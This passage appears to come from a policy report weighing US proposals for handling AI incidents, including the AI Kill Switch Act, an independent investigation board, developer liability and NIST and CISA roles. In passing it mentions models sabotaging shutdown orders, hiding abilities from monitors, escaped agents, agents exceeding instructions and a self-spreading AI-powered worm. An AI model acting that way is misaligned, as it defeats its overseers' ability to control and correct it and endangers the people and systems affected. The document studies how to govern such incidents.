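
The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would change CISA most. It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, issue an order if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its abilities from monitoring systems, or pursued a goal that its developer never intended. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the developer would carry out the order, and the government could start with a milder measure than a shutdown, such as disabling one capability. Developers would have to report such incidents within 15 days, and defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

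This would bring misalignment into CISA's work but would not hold back a release. The powers would apply only after an incident outside structured testing, so the Hugging Face break-in probably would not have counted. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, that would exclude a new model on its first day of sale. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its session ends in early January. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, so the bill has a better chance in the next Congress than its progress so far suggests.

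Senator Ed Markey's bill would put investigations outside CISA. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a five-member board with subpoena power and an anonymous system for reporting near misses. The board in the ROOT CAUSE Act could not regulate, its findings would not expose anyone to liability, and its reported terms do not mention subpoenas. Markey's version looks stronger for AI incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigators could examine, which would be harder to do with a board that could demand records. Keeping the board outside CISA would also help because CISA advises the companies that the board might have to criticize.

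### Partners, standard-setters and regulators

People who favor working with CISA can point out that its staff already talk to victims every day, that it has some support in both parties, and that it doesn't attack foreign networks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* criticizes alliances with security officials, and critics of this kind would answer that where the information goes next matters more than the partner's mandate. Current arrangements support them, because the NSA is one of two named recipients of voluntary reports on escaped agents and a Pentagon official is designing the next channel. But an advocate who refuses to deal with CISA will not remove the NSA or the Pentagon official, and would lose an agency that has reason to want narrower sharing.

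Senator Josh Hawley distrusts the companies more than he distrusts the security agencies. "No to them writing the regulations," he told a hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. He and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents that they knew, or should have known, were capable of it. Liability would give developers a stronger reason to contain their agents than any CISA guidance, but it would also give their lawyers a reason to keep incidents quiet. Congress would therefore need to pair it with a duty to report incidents or some protection for companies that come forward.

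NIST appeals to people who want technical judgment without involving law enforcement or intelligence agencies. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans to create a community of organizations that compare lessons from AI incidents. Like CISA, NIST cannot punish developers, so they are likely to be candid with it. Developers also help shape its advice through a group on containing agents, which commented on the October practices. NIST can define a good misalignment test, but another body would have to require companies to pass it.

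Both NIST and CISA could miss a good deal if they hear only from the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent reporting that also covers open models and widely used agents. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models anyone can run locally could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between machines) that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer would be monitoring such a worm, but a hospital it infected might well call CISA, so CISA is better placed than NIST to collect these reports.

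A regulator could require a test and block a release. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objects that companies tend to do no more than a government standard requires, which creates "a sort of false baseline of safety". He was criticizing the Kill Switch Act (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Reason, 2026), but his point applies equally to a pass mark on a misalignment test. His alternative, in which companies compete on safety, looks weaker after a summer when four large developers disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their instructions while no federal standard was in place.

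Congress could also remove the duties that states have created. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers audits and incident reporting, but as introduced it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those areas. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported, but she had not yet published the text. The choice between the two versions may affect reports of deceptive models more than any change CISA makes to its form.
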